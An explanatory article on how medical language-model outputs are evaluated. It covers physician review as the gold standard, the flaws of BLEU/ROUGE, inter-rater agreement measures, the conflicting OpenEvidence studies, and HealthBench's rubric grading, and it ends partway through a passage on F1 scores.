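# Expert human evaluation of language model outputs in healthcare and other high-stakes fields: why it is the gold standard and why it does not scale

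## Why expert judgement is the standard for medical text

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce a lot of medical text. Hospitals use them to condense patient records and draft discharge letters, and patients ask them about symptoms and drugs. Before anyone relies on an output (the text a model produces for one request), someone has to check its quality. The accepted method is expert review, in which people qualified in the field, usually physicians, read and rate a sample of outputs. Expert review is slow and expensive. Researchers have proposed many cheaper methods, and they usually test a new one by comparing its scores with those of physicians.

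In August and September 2024, ten physicians at the University of California, San Diego, tried a tool, built into the electronic health record, that summarises a patient's earlier notes. Such tools are needed because many records are very long. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that one in five patients admitted to hospital arrives with a record about as long as *Moby-Dick*. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) analyses the physicians' written comments on 147 summaries. Praise was the most common kind of comment, but there were also 46 reports of missing information and 5 of hallucination, meaning a statement that the record does not support. One of those five concerned a summary that described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed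 heart valve, as moderate when the cardiology note called it "severe".

The tool ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023, which could process only a few notes at a time, so these counts are a poor guide to current systems. The valve example is still relevant because "moderate aortic stenosis" is a fluent, plausible phrase, and someone who read only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it.

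### The missing answer key

A computer can mark a multiple-choice exam question because the question has a correct option. It can't mark a summary of a medical record this way, because many different summaries would serve a physician well, and two good ones may share few sentences. A hospital using a model to write these summaries also has no physician's summary of the same record to use as a reference, because, as Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) point out in *OmitEHR*, that is the document the model is there to write.

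Old records include physicians' summaries, which researchers use as reference answers when testing models. To examine how well this works, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, broke the physicians' discharge summaries from 200 hospital admissions into 33,522 single facts and had a language model look for each one in the notes from earlier in the stay. It found support for only 18.8% of them. The rest may still be correct, because a physician writing a discharge summary draws on decisions made that day, conversations with the patient and plans for follow-up, which may not appear in any earlier note. But a model that works from those notes and reproduces every supported fact would still recover less than a fifth of the facts in the reference summaries.

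The physician's text also omitted 3,574 of the 6,814 supported facts in one model's summaries, and some of the omitted facts may have been worth including. A plain comparison with the reference counts them all as surplus. The 18.8% figure depends on a language model's verdicts under a strict rule (the notes had to support a fact directly, and clinical plausibility did not count). A more lenient reader would probably find a higher share, but it would have to be far higher for the reference to serve as an answer key.

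Reference texts can also contain mistakes. In a small audit in *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* (2026), four of ten physician-written notes gave the wrong number of days since the operation. Physicians also do not always write the better text. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (2026), reviewers who did not know the source of each text rated AI-written one-line summaries above physicians' own for accuracy, completeness and clinical usefulness. Scoring the AI summaries by their similarity to the physicians' versions would have penalized them for being different.

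### What word-overlap scores measure

The best-known automatic scores measure how closely an output's wording matches a reference text written by a person. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced a score for machine translation as an "automated understudy to skilled human judges", for when developers need quick or frequent evaluations. *ROUGE* (2004) applied the idea to summaries. Both count the words and word sequences that the two texts share. BLEU-1, the simplest version, is roughly the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

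Suppose the reference and the output are these:

- "Chest CT shows no evidence of pulmonary embolism, and the patient remains on aspirin."
- "Chest CT shows clear evidence of pulmonary embolism, and the patient remains on aspirin."

Suppose a model changes "no evidence" to "clear evidence" in a fourteen-word sentence about pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung's arteries that can kill. Thirteen of the fourteen words still match, so the output scores 93 out of 100 on both BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L. BLEU-4, which also counts matching runs of two, three and four words, gives 78, but the score would be the same if the model had replaced "no" with "zero", which preserves the meaning. These metrics count all words equally, even though the clinical meaning of this sentence depends mainly on one.

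A correct output can even come out behind a wrong one. *Diagnostic Captioning* (2021), a survey of systems that write reports on medical images, gives an example about a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with fluid around both lungs (pleural effusions):

| Text | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: "Pneumothorax is seen. Bilateral pleural effusions continue." | | |
| Correct: "Pneumothorax is observed on radiograph. Bilateral pleural effusions continue to be seen." | 58.3 | 66.3 |
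| Wrong: "No pneumothorax is observed. Bilateral pleural effusions continue." | 75.0 | 81.0 |

Six of the wrong text's eight words occur in the reference, which makes 75%. Seven of the correct text's twelve words match, which makes 58%. The correct text scores lower because it is longer, even though the other text denies a collapsed lung.

Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluency*, tested the problem by altering reports of spine scans in controlled ways and recording the change in BERTScore, a newer measure that compares numerical representations of the words' meanings and so gives credit for synonyms. Reversing a negation lowered the score by 6.6%, the same as harmless paraphrasing. Moving a finding to the wrong vertebrae lowered it by 5.3%, while adding standard headers and repeating sentences lowered it by 11.5%. Some of their classifications are debatable, such as treating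 a swap of "stenosis" and "narrowing" as a clinical error, but those for reversing or moving a finding are hard to dispute.

Other researchers compare the findings in two reports instead of the words. This helps with negation, but the software has to recognise each finding first. In another example from *Diagnostic Captioning*, the labelling program recognised only one of three findings in a correct paraphrase, and the paraphrase scored no better than a text that contradicted the reference.

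Overlap scores have some value. In *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026), which dealt with reports on a type of 3D X-ray scan, higher BLEU and ROUGE-L scores went with better rankings from clinicians, with correlations of about 0.55 in magnitude. *RadEval* (2025) compared automatic scores with radiologists' counts of significant errors and found mixed results. Among candidate reports on the same examination, BLEU was one of the three best measures, but when all the reports were pooled, neither BLEU nor ROUGE was significantly related to the number of errors. Overlap scores can therefore help a developer choose between two versions of a report, but they are of little use to a hospital that wants to know whether a particular report is safe.

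### What "gold standard" means

Papers on medical language models routinely call human evaluation the gold standard. In medicine, the term means the reference test against which others are measured, which need not be perfect. Cardoso, Pereira and colleagues (2014), in *What is gold standard and what is ground truth?*, describe it as "merely the best available one". *Scope and challenges of machine learning-based diagnosis and prognosis in clinical dentistry* instead calls the best available method a reference standard and keeps "gold standard" for one without error. Physicians make errors when they rate summaries, so human evaluation is a gold standard only in the first sense.

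*Screening for Alcohol Problems* describes how gold standard tests are usually used in medicine. They take too much time or money for mass screening, so clinicians use them to settle a diagnosis and to check how far they can trust the quick tests. Expert review plays the same role for medical text, where automatic scores are the quick tests.

Agreement among experts does not prove that they are right. Cardoso and colleagues give the example of three orthodontists who sorted scans of a seam in the palate into five stages of maturity and agreed closely. Cardoso and colleagues would not call the method a gold standard, because nobody had checked the scans against the tissue itself. Physicians who rate a summary are in much the same position, since they may all agree that it is safe and all be mistaken. The equivalent check would be to see what later happens to the patient, which a rating exercise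 does not include.

### The argument for expert judgement

Why should clinicians have this role? Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. The quality of a medical text depends on its context, on what it leaves out, and on the harm a mistake could do.
2. Only people with clinical training can weigh these things reliably.
3. Clinicians answer for what happens when someone acts on the text.

The conclusion is that researchers should check other measures against clinicians' judgement.

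The San Diego comments illustrate that whether a fact belongs in a summary depends on who is reading and why. One physician complained that a summary left out a patient's work-up for a kidney transplant. Another was interested in a colonoscopy but got a list of problems that included bunions and chicken pox. Neither physician complained of a false statement. Kahl and colleagues note that emergency physicians and primary care physicians look for different things in the same record.

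Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because the reviewer has no statement to check. The reviewer must go through the record, decide which facts matter, and see whether the summary includes them. Omissions are also common, though they may not always outnumber false statements by as much as they did in San Diego. Lin and colleagues cite an evaluation of GPT-4's emergency department summaries in which 47% contained omissions and 42% hallucinations. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain*, count a fact as omitted if a medical professional would have included it, so their definition depends on expert judgement. Short of following patients to see who comes to harm, it is hard to think of a standard for omissions that does not depend on clinicians.

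The claim that only trained people can do the weighing is the one that could become false as the alternatives improve. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies and concluded that human evaluation "will likely remain the gold standard in the near future". Their reasons were that numerical scores do not capture clinical usefulness, and that language models were too prone to poor summaries and misinformation to evaluate other models' work. That was their view in September 2024, and they limited it to the near future.

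An alternative to expert evaluation is the automated judge, a language model that evaluates a model's outputs. It typically receives the patient's notes, the output and scoring instructions. Unlike BLEU or ROUGE, it can work without a reference text. By May 2025, Croxford and colleagues had reported strong agreement between one such judge and physicians.

A model can learn some of this weighing. Lin and colleagues trained a model on thousands of old hospital summaries to predict which sentences in a record a clinician would have covered, then used it to flag what an AI summary had left out. For each of 25 admissions, two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidate omissions from this method and the top ten from another, in which a general language model had judged what was important. The clinicians did not know which method had produced each candidate. The trained model found an average of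 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed, compared with 3.3 for the other method. This counts against a strict reading of the second premise, but the conclusion mostly holds because the model learned from clinicians' past choices and clinicians still judged the results.

Accountability is a different sort of reason to rely on physicians. A physician who used the San Diego tool was responsible for verifying the summary and, according to Kahl and colleagues, would be liable for acting on an error in it. This is a good reason to keep clinicians in charge of decisions and for them to check the record before treating a patient, but a weaker reason to trust their ratings of sample outputs. Liability may make people careful, but it does not make them accurate, and a physician who scores a hundred outputs for a study is not treating any of the patients.

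### Measuring agreement between raters

Two clinicians may still judge the same text differently. Without an answer key, the easiest way to check their ratings is to see how much they agree. Researchers report this agreement in several ways, which can give very different impressions.

Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which two raters (people or models that give a score, a label or a preference) reach the same verdict. Say two physicians label 100 answers as safe or unsafe:

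| | Physician B: safe | Physician B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician A: safe | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Physician A: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers, so percent agreement is 90%. But each of them calls 90% of the answers safe, and two people who did that at random would often coincide. They would both say "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers and both say "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance alone. Cohen's kappa subtracts this. With $p_o$ for observed and $p_e$ for chance agreement,

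$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Lin and colleagues call values of 0.41 and 0.45 moderate, and Kahl and colleagues call 0.64 substantial. The 0.44 here reflects disagreement about unsafe answers that the 90% figure obscures. Physician B passed five of the ten answers that Physician A thought unsafe. If both physicians had called the same 45 answers safe and another 45 unsafe, and still split on the same ten, percent agreement would remain 90%, but chance agreement would drop to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.80.

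For scores on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for completeness, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs and not from the raters:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between outputs}}{\text{variance between outputs} + \text{variance from raters and noise}}$$

Like kappa, the ICC depends on the outputs being rated as well as on the raters. If the outputs contribute a variance of 0.9 and the raters and noise together contribute 0.3, the ICC is 0.75. If the same raters, working just as carefully, score a batch of outputs that are about equally good, with a variance of only 0.1, the ICC falls to 0.25.

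Kappa and the ICC can differ widely on the same data. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026) had 31 Belgian clinicians answer mostly yes-or-no questions about 30 AI summaries. The median kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36, while the ICC was 0.945. Deschepper and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the large majority of "yes" answers, which can lower kappa and raise the ICC. The size of the panel may matter just as much. An ICC can describe either a single rater or the average of a whole panel, and averaging reduces the effect of individual differences. By the standard Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.36 for one clinician becomes about 0.95 for the average of 31.

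## How physicians review outputs: rating scales and head-to-head comparison

Physicians review outputs in two main ways. They score each output on its own, for instance from 1 to 5 for accuracy, or they compare two outputs for the same request head-to-head and say which is better. With either method, a team generally picks cases, recruits and trains raters, hides which system or person wrote each text, collects the ratings, settles disagreements and analyses the results.

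Tam and colleagues developed a procedure for this from the 142 studies they reviewed. They call it QUEST, after the initials of its five principles, and divide it into three phases: planning; implementation and adjudication; and scoring and review.

### Planning the review

The team planning a review first writes down the goal, the exact task, who will use the output or be affected by it, and what would count as success. Each use needs its own plan. If a hospital's model summarises notes in the emergency department and also answers patients' questions in primary care, the hospital needs two reviews, because a good summary and a good answer to a worried patient have little in common.

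The team then chooses what to rate. QUEST has 17 dimensions, grouped under the five principles. The last column shows shortened versions of questions from the reviewed studies.

| Principle | Dimensions | Example of a question for raters |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of information | Accuracy, relevance, currency, comprehensiveness, consistency, agreement with established facts, usefulness | Were the suggested diagnoses all plausible? |
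| Understanding and reasoning | Understanding, reasoning | Is there evidence of correct reasoning steps? |
| Expression style and persona | Clarity, empathy | Does the answer show empathy, yes or no? |
| Safety and harm | Bias, harm, awareness of its own limits, fabrication | Does the answer contain potentially harmful information? |
| Trust and confidence | Trust, satisfaction | How satisfied were you, from 1 to 10? |

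Few reviews would use all 17. Tam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to test summaries of emergency department notes. Its clinicians put accuracy and comprehensiveness first and care less about currency (whether the information is up to date). They mark bias as present or absent and grade harm on an existing scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

The hospital takes at least 130 notes and tries to make them representative of its patient population. That number comes from the upper range of sample sizes in earlier studies, not from a calculation of how many notes a team needs to detect a given rate of error. Four physicians, two nurses and a pharmacist rate the summaries, because people in these professions will read them. After two hours of training, the raters apply the guidelines to ten summaries, with the original records at hand, and discuss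 where they differed. The team then revises the guidelines, and the raters have two weeks to rate the remaining summaries.

Deschepper and colleagues followed QUEST in setting up their evaluation of GPT-4o's letter summaries in Belgium. They first held a workshop where 26 participants discussed the design of the rating tool. The raters later got a manual, a live demonstration and a list of answers to common questions. For each summary, they answered 61 yes-or-no questions about layout (is the requested section there?) and 33 about content, then gave an overall rating on a four-point scale with no neutral option. Raters who found the content wrong had to identify the error and say whether information was missing, irrelevant or made up.

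Raters were nearly unanimous on the layout questions, with a median of 96.8% on the same side. The median for the content questions was 83.9%, and raters agreed least on the medication section. Content influenced the overall rating of a summary, but layout had no detectable effect.

### Blinding and settling disagreements

A physician who knows that a chatbot wrote a text may look harder for errors, or be more lenient because the product is famous. Blinding is meant to remove that influence. Of the 142 studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, 41 (29%) reported blinding, 20 (14%) reported that the raters knew the source, and 80 (56%) reported neither. Some of those 80 may have blinded their raters, and there is little to conceal when a study evaluates a single model without a comparison. But when physicians prefer a model's answers to a colleague's, readers need to know whether the physicians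 could tell which was which.

After the raters finish, the team measures how well they agree. If agreement is low, a panel of experts reviews the disagreements, the team rewrites the guidelines and retrains the raters, and they rate again. Tam and colleagues suggest repeating this until raters reach consensus, for example a Cohen's kappa of 0.7. The Belgian clinicians' median agreement was about half that, despite their preparation. After the final round, the team takes the mean or median score on each dimension and compares the results with automatic measures.

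It isn't obvious that a team should retrain its raters until their agreement reaches 0.7. Raters who have argued over examples and rewritten the rules together will agree more, but partly because they have learned one team's rules. Another hospital could get its raters to 0.7 with different rules and score the same summaries differently. The threshold is also harder to reach when nearly all the summaries are good. Reporting agreement from both the first and last rounds would at least let readers see how much of it came from the retraining.

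Later studies are not much more uniform. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies published up to July 2025, 33 of them from that year. Studies used the same word for different things. "Usefulness," for example, was closer to relevance in one study, completeness in another and clarity in a third. Five studies did not define their criteria. Rating scales ranged from three points to twelve, and only two studies relied solely on a validated instrument, meaning a questionnaire that its developers had tested to see how well it works.

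Yang and colleagues also noticed mismatches between raters and questions, such as clinicians judging whether patients would understand a text. Physicians are poorly placed to judge this because the words that confuse patients are often ones physicians use every day. By their count, only 12 of the 71 studies assessed whether an output could cause harm.

Many of these studies probably began before Tam and colleagues published QUEST in September 2024, so the review is not a fair test of whether the framework helped. But it shows why scores of "4.2 out of 5 for accuracy" from two different studies may not be comparable.

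### PDSQI-9, an instrument for summaries

Hospitals no longer need to write their own questionnaire for rating summaries of patient records. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduced PDSQI-9, which has nine attributes. Seven come from an older form for grading clinicians' notes: accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct and synthesised. A synthesised summary connects the facts into a picture of the patient instead of merely listing them. The two new attributes are "cited", which is whether statements point to the notes they came from, and "stigmatising", which is whether the language demeans the patient.

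The developers settled the attributes and their wording in a three-round semi-Delphi process, in which experts comment on successive drafts until they broadly agree. They then had models summarize real patients' records, with each summary drawing on several notes. After training, seven physicians evaluated 779 summaries.

Researchers validating such a form check several things, including whether its scores distinguish good summaries from bad ones, which they did here. Researchers also measure how consistent the attributes are with one another, using Cronbach's alpha. Alpha approaches 1 when a summary that scores well on one attribute tends to score well on the others, and here it was 0.879. A high alpha is usually a good sign for a questionnaire, but it could also result from physicians who like a summary giving it higher scores on every attribute.

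Reliability depends on which figure one reads. The ICC was 0.867, but it describes averaged ratings. If the average covers all seven physicians, the Spearman–Brown formula run backwards gives about 0.48 for one of them:

$$r_1 = \frac{0.867}{7 - 6 \times 0.867} \approx 0.48$$

Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for any number of raters, was 0.575. A hospital that has one physician review each summary can expect reliability closer to these lower figures than to 0.867.

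*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) shows how much reliability improves when several raters' scores are averaged. Clinicians rated chatbot and clinician answers to questions about diabetes and glucose-monitor readings. For overall quality, the ICC was 0.272 for a single rater and 0.529 for the average of three. For clinical accuracy, the single-rater ICC was 0.087, so less than a tenth of the variation in those scores came from real differences between the answers. Perhaps nearly all the answers were accurate, which would leave little difference to detect. Still, when a single clinician scores one answer 5 for accuracy and another 4, the difference means very little.

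### Comparing two answers side by side

One problem with scores is that physicians use rating scales differently. Suppose a strict physician would give answer A 3 points and answer B 2, while a lenient colleague would give them 5 and 4. If the strict physician scores only A and the lenient one scores only B, B wins by 4 to 3, even though both physicians think A is better. A head-to-head comparison avoids this because the same person judges both answers, so their strictness applies to both. However, it doesn't show whether either answer is good enough, and a dangerous answer can win if the other is worse.

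Feng, Patel and colleagues used this format on a large scale in June 2026 in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They compared OpenEvidence, a tool that answers physicians' clinical questions and cites the medical literature, with three general-purpose models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The questions came from a single week of OpenEvidence's own traffic. The initial sample had 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, half with patient details and half without. It excluded follow-up questions and requests for tasks such as translation. A language model lightly reworded each question to protect privacy. The public dataset, Real-POCQi (for "real-world point-of-care queries"), contains the 620 questions, from 30 specialties, that received at least one rating. Many of the published examples are short look-ups, such as what size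 separates a lung nodule from a lung mass, or how soon after delivery to recheck blood sugar in a woman with prediabetes.

OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 US physicians, of whom 214 responded and 149 (1.2% of those invited) completed the evaluation. The 149 worked in 36 states, and 78 of them had OpenEvidence accounts. They received questions from their own specialties and averaged about eight comparisons each.

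For each question the software picked two of the four systems at random and showed their answers in identical formatting, without names. A hundred physicians saw only the text. The other 49 also saw the citations, which Feng and colleagues treated as a secondary analysis because the style of citation can give a system away. The physicians then answered five questions:

- Accuracy: which response is more factually accurate?
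- Clinical utility: which is more useful for providing good care?
- Source quality: which has more authoritative sources behind it?
- Verifiability: which is easier to verify?
- Completeness: which addresses the question more completely?

Every question had five possible replies, from "A is much better" through "about equal" to "B is much better".

Physicians took a median of 127 seconds per comparison, and Feng and colleagues excluded 18 comparisons that took under ten seconds. One pair of answers they print, on yearly blood tests after weight-loss surgery, is nearly 600 words long. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, reading it once would take more than two minutes, not counting the time to answer the five questions. If that pair is typical, most physicians must have judged accuracy from what they already knew, without looking anything up. That may be fine when a specialist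 reviews answers to a routine question, but it is unlikely to catch a wrong dose or outdated guideline that the specialist also believes is correct.

The source-quality ratings are odder, because physicians in the main analysis had to say which answer had the better sources without seeing the citations. They could go by guidelines named in the text or by how authoritative the answer sounded.

### How far the physicians agreed

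When two physicians judged the same pair of answers in the same display, they agreed 74.1% to 76.9% of the time, depending on the criterion. Feng and colleagues counted replies as agreeing if they were at most one step apart, for example if one physician found A somewhat better and the other found the answers about equal.

When answers within one step of each other count as agreement, chance alone produces a lot of it. Suppose physicians choose "about equal" 40% of the time, each "somewhat better" option 20% and each "much better" option 10%. Two physicians answering at random at these rates would be within one step of each other 66% of the time.

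Weighted kappa corrects for this. It also counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With the quadratic weights that Feng and colleagues used, a gap of $d$ steps on the five-point scale costs $(d/4)^2$, so one step costs 1/16 and opposite extremes cost 1. Then

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average cost observed}}{\text{average cost expected by chance}}$$

Kappa was 0.09 for verifiability and between 0.23 and 0.38 for the other four criteria. A common convention classes kappas between 0.21 and 0.40 as only fair, though Feng and colleagues call their values in this range "moderate to high". The values may also be imprecise. Each question received 1.9 ratings on average, spread over different pairs of systems and two displays, so two physicians probably rarely judged exactly the same thing.

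Even when agreement is low, the dataset's 1,156 comparisons can still show which system physicians generally prefer, because disagreements about single answers tend to cancel out over that many. One physician's verdict on a pair is only weak evidence about that pair.

### Who won

Feng and colleagues summarised the results as win differences. For two systems A and B, this is

$$\Delta_{A,B} = P(A \text{ better}) - P(B \text{ better})$$

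On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, a win difference of about 30 percentage points. The remaining 40% were ties. The figures below average each system's win difference over its three opponents, for physicians who saw only the text.

| Criterion | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
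| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence ranked first on every measure and GPT-5.5 ranked last. Gemini and Claude were nearly tied on accuracy. Much of OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy came from mild preferences. When Feng and colleagues counted only "much better" as a win, the lead shrank from 24.7 points to 9.6. Language models that judged the same pairs generally picked the same winner but ranked the others differently.

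Length explains some of the pattern. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as both more accurate and more complete. When GPT-5.5's answer was the longer one, its accuracy deficit disappeared. But OpenEvidence still led by 17.2 points on accuracy when its answer was shorter, so length can't account for its win.

Familiarity may also have helped OpenEvidence. Its lead on accuracy was 33.8 points among physicians with an OpenEvidence account and 22.6 points among the others. Regular users might recognise its style despite the blinding, or they might use the product because they like that kind of answer.

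OpenEvidence also helped design the data collection for the study that its product won, ran the collection, and paid the physicians. None of the authors is affiliated with the company. They fixed the analysis plan in advance, and Jean Feng analyzed the data without knowing which system was which. They also published the questions, answers and ratings. These steps guard against a team picking the most flattering analysis, but they don't address how the data were collected. The questions came from the company's own customers, and the company sent the invitations. If the emails carried its name, physicians could have guessed that OpenEvidence was one of the systems.

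### A study with the opposite winner

Days before those invitations went out, *Nature Medicine* had published a study by a team at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, in which general-purpose models scored higher than specialized clinical tools. *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and a similar product, UpToDate Expert AI.

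Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that the study team first had three language models assess answers to 500 questions from two public benchmarks. After peer reviewers objected that general-purpose models had trained on the benchmark answers, the team added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three of the twelve participating physicians, blinded to the source, rated each response.

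The physician evaluations in the two studies differed in almost every respect:

| | NYU Langone study | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | An enterprise ChatGPT system | OpenEvidence |
| Number of questions | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Matched by specialty | Not reported | Yes |
| Format | Each answer alone, four-point scale with a rubric (written scoring rules) | Two answers side by side, five-point preference |
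| Criteria | Correctness, clarity, completeness, safety | Accuracy, utility, source quality, verifiability, completeness |
| Winner | General-purpose models | OpenEvidence |

The source of the questions may well explain the split, because physicians do not send the same questions to every tool. Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher who had no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups such as a drug dose and takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model. If others do the same, each study tested the systems mostly on the kind of question that its source already attracted.

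In a separate benchmark, the type of question changed which system came first. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten systems on Chinese-language material. OpenEvidence came seventh on standardised scenarios, which state the clinical question and supply the facts needed to answer it. It came first when systems received a real laboratory report and had to work out the problem themselves. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.19, though with so few systems the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.51 to 0.73. An automated grader scored the answers, and Zhao and colleagues had to use OpenEvidence through its website, unlike the other models. The result also conflicts with Rodman's division of labour, since the laboratory reports were the less straightforward task, so it is hard to predict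 which systems a given type of question will favour.

The questions probably do not explain the whole difference in results, and the grading or the systems probably differed too. Both teams also used HealthBench, a public set of health conversations. The NYU team had language models grade the answers, and general-purpose models came out ahead. Feng and colleagues had physicians compare pairs of answers to 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence won again, by a smaller margin of 14.1 points on accuracy. The two teams may have used different HealthBench questions, but neither took them from its own favoured product.

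The difference in format is a less convincing explanation for the conflicting results than it first appears. On a four-point scale, two good answers can both get full marks, though a physician who sees them side by side may still prefer one. That would turn a clear win in one study into a tie in the other. For a win to become a loss, the raters would have to value different things. A rubric could cause this by giving points for items a specialist would not care about or by leaving out items that matter.

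Source quality and verifiability are criteria that favour a product built around citations, such as OpenEvidence. Clarity may favour general-purpose models, which Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, described to Spichak as more fluent and conversational. But OpenEvidence also led on accuracy and completeness, and the NYU study used close equivalents of both.

The remaining factor is who the raters were. Specialists may catch errors in their own field that other physicians miss, which would favour whichever system makes fewer of them. Familiarity could also favour either system. If the twelve NYU physicians were used to ChatGPT, they may have preferred its style, as OpenEvidence's customers seem to have preferred OpenEvidence's. Neither study can separate these effects, and with only twelve raters from one institution, a shared habit could affect the result.

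Newer versions of the general-purpose models probably did not cause the reversal. Feng and colleagues tested later releases of GPT and Claude than the NYU team did, which should have helped the general-purpose models. OpenEvidence may also have improved in the meantime, but its releases have no version numbers, so outsiders cannot easily tell.

Both studies have also drawn questions about conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the NYU paper, alleging that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and published after it refused. Eric Oermann, who led the work, replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests under the journal's rules and stood by the results. Spichak notes that the team first submitted the paper in December 2025, six months before it appeared.

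Feng and colleagues could not determine the cause of the disagreement, because the NYU team had released its rubric but only a sample of its questions. The data from Feng's team are public, so specialists could test one possible cause, the scoring format, by scoring the Real-POCQi answers one at a time with the NYU rubric. If OpenEvidence still came first, the format would be unlikely to explain the opposite results.

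## Rubrics: writing expert judgement down once

Physicians' ratings of one model do not carry over to the next, so someone has to recruit physicians again for each release. With a rubric, a written list of criteria with rules for scoring them, physicians decide once, in advance, what a good answer to a particular question should contain and avoid. A language model then checks every new answer against their list.

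PDSQI-9 is a rubric in the broad sense, but it uses the same nine attributes for every patient, so the rater still has to work out what "thorough" means for each one. Most of the rubrics in this section are each written for a single case, with criteria such as "tells the user to call an ambulance" that leave the grader much less to interpret.

### How HealthBench works

The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 physicians from 60 countries worked on its 5,000 conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and scoring a model's reply takes four steps:

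1. Physicians write criteria for the conversation. There are 48,562 in total, or about ten per conversation, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Positive criteria describe what a reply should do, and negative ones what it should not.
2. The model under test writes its reply.
3. A second model, GPT-4.1, reads the conversation and the reply and decides whether the reply meets a criterion. It does this separately for each one.
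4. A program adds up the points for the criteria met and divides by the maximum possible, which is the sum of the positive points.

With $p_i$ for the points of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ equal to 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not,

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,p_i}{\sum_{p_i>0} p_i}$$

"Meeting" a negative criterion means doing what the physicians warned against, so it costs points. Suppose a user writes that one side of her father's face has suddenly drooped and he can't lift his arm, which are signs of a stroke. An invented rubric might look like this:

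| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance at once | +10 | Met | Met |
| Says to note when the symptoms began | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Explains that treatment works best early | +3 | Met | Not met |
| Suggests giving aspirin while waiting | −8 | Met | Not met |
| Total | | 10 | 10 |

The maximum is 18, so both replies score 10/18, or 0.56. But Reply B is merely brief, while Reply A recommends a drug that could make things worse if the stroke is a bleed. Only the scores on the separate criteria show which reply is dangerous. A reply that suggested only aspirin would score −0.44. Single replies can score below zero, although the reported average cannot.

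Besides criteria written for a single conversation, HealthBench has 34 "consensus" criteria that many conversations share. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. About 85% of the criteria it used were specific to one conversation, and 30% described content to avoid.

### Checking the grader against physicians

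The method depends on GPT-4.1 applying the criteria as a physician would. To test this, OpenAI had physicians grade replies against the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports 60,896 grades from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply paired with one criterion. Most cases were graded by two physicians.

The physicians decided "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always said "met" would be right on 77% of the grades while catching no failures at all. OpenAI therefore used macro F1, which gives the two verdicts equal weight. For "not met", precision $P$ is the share of the grader's "not met" verdicts that the physicians shared, and recall $R$ is the share of the physicians' "not met" verdicts that the grader also gave. F1 combines them:

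$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

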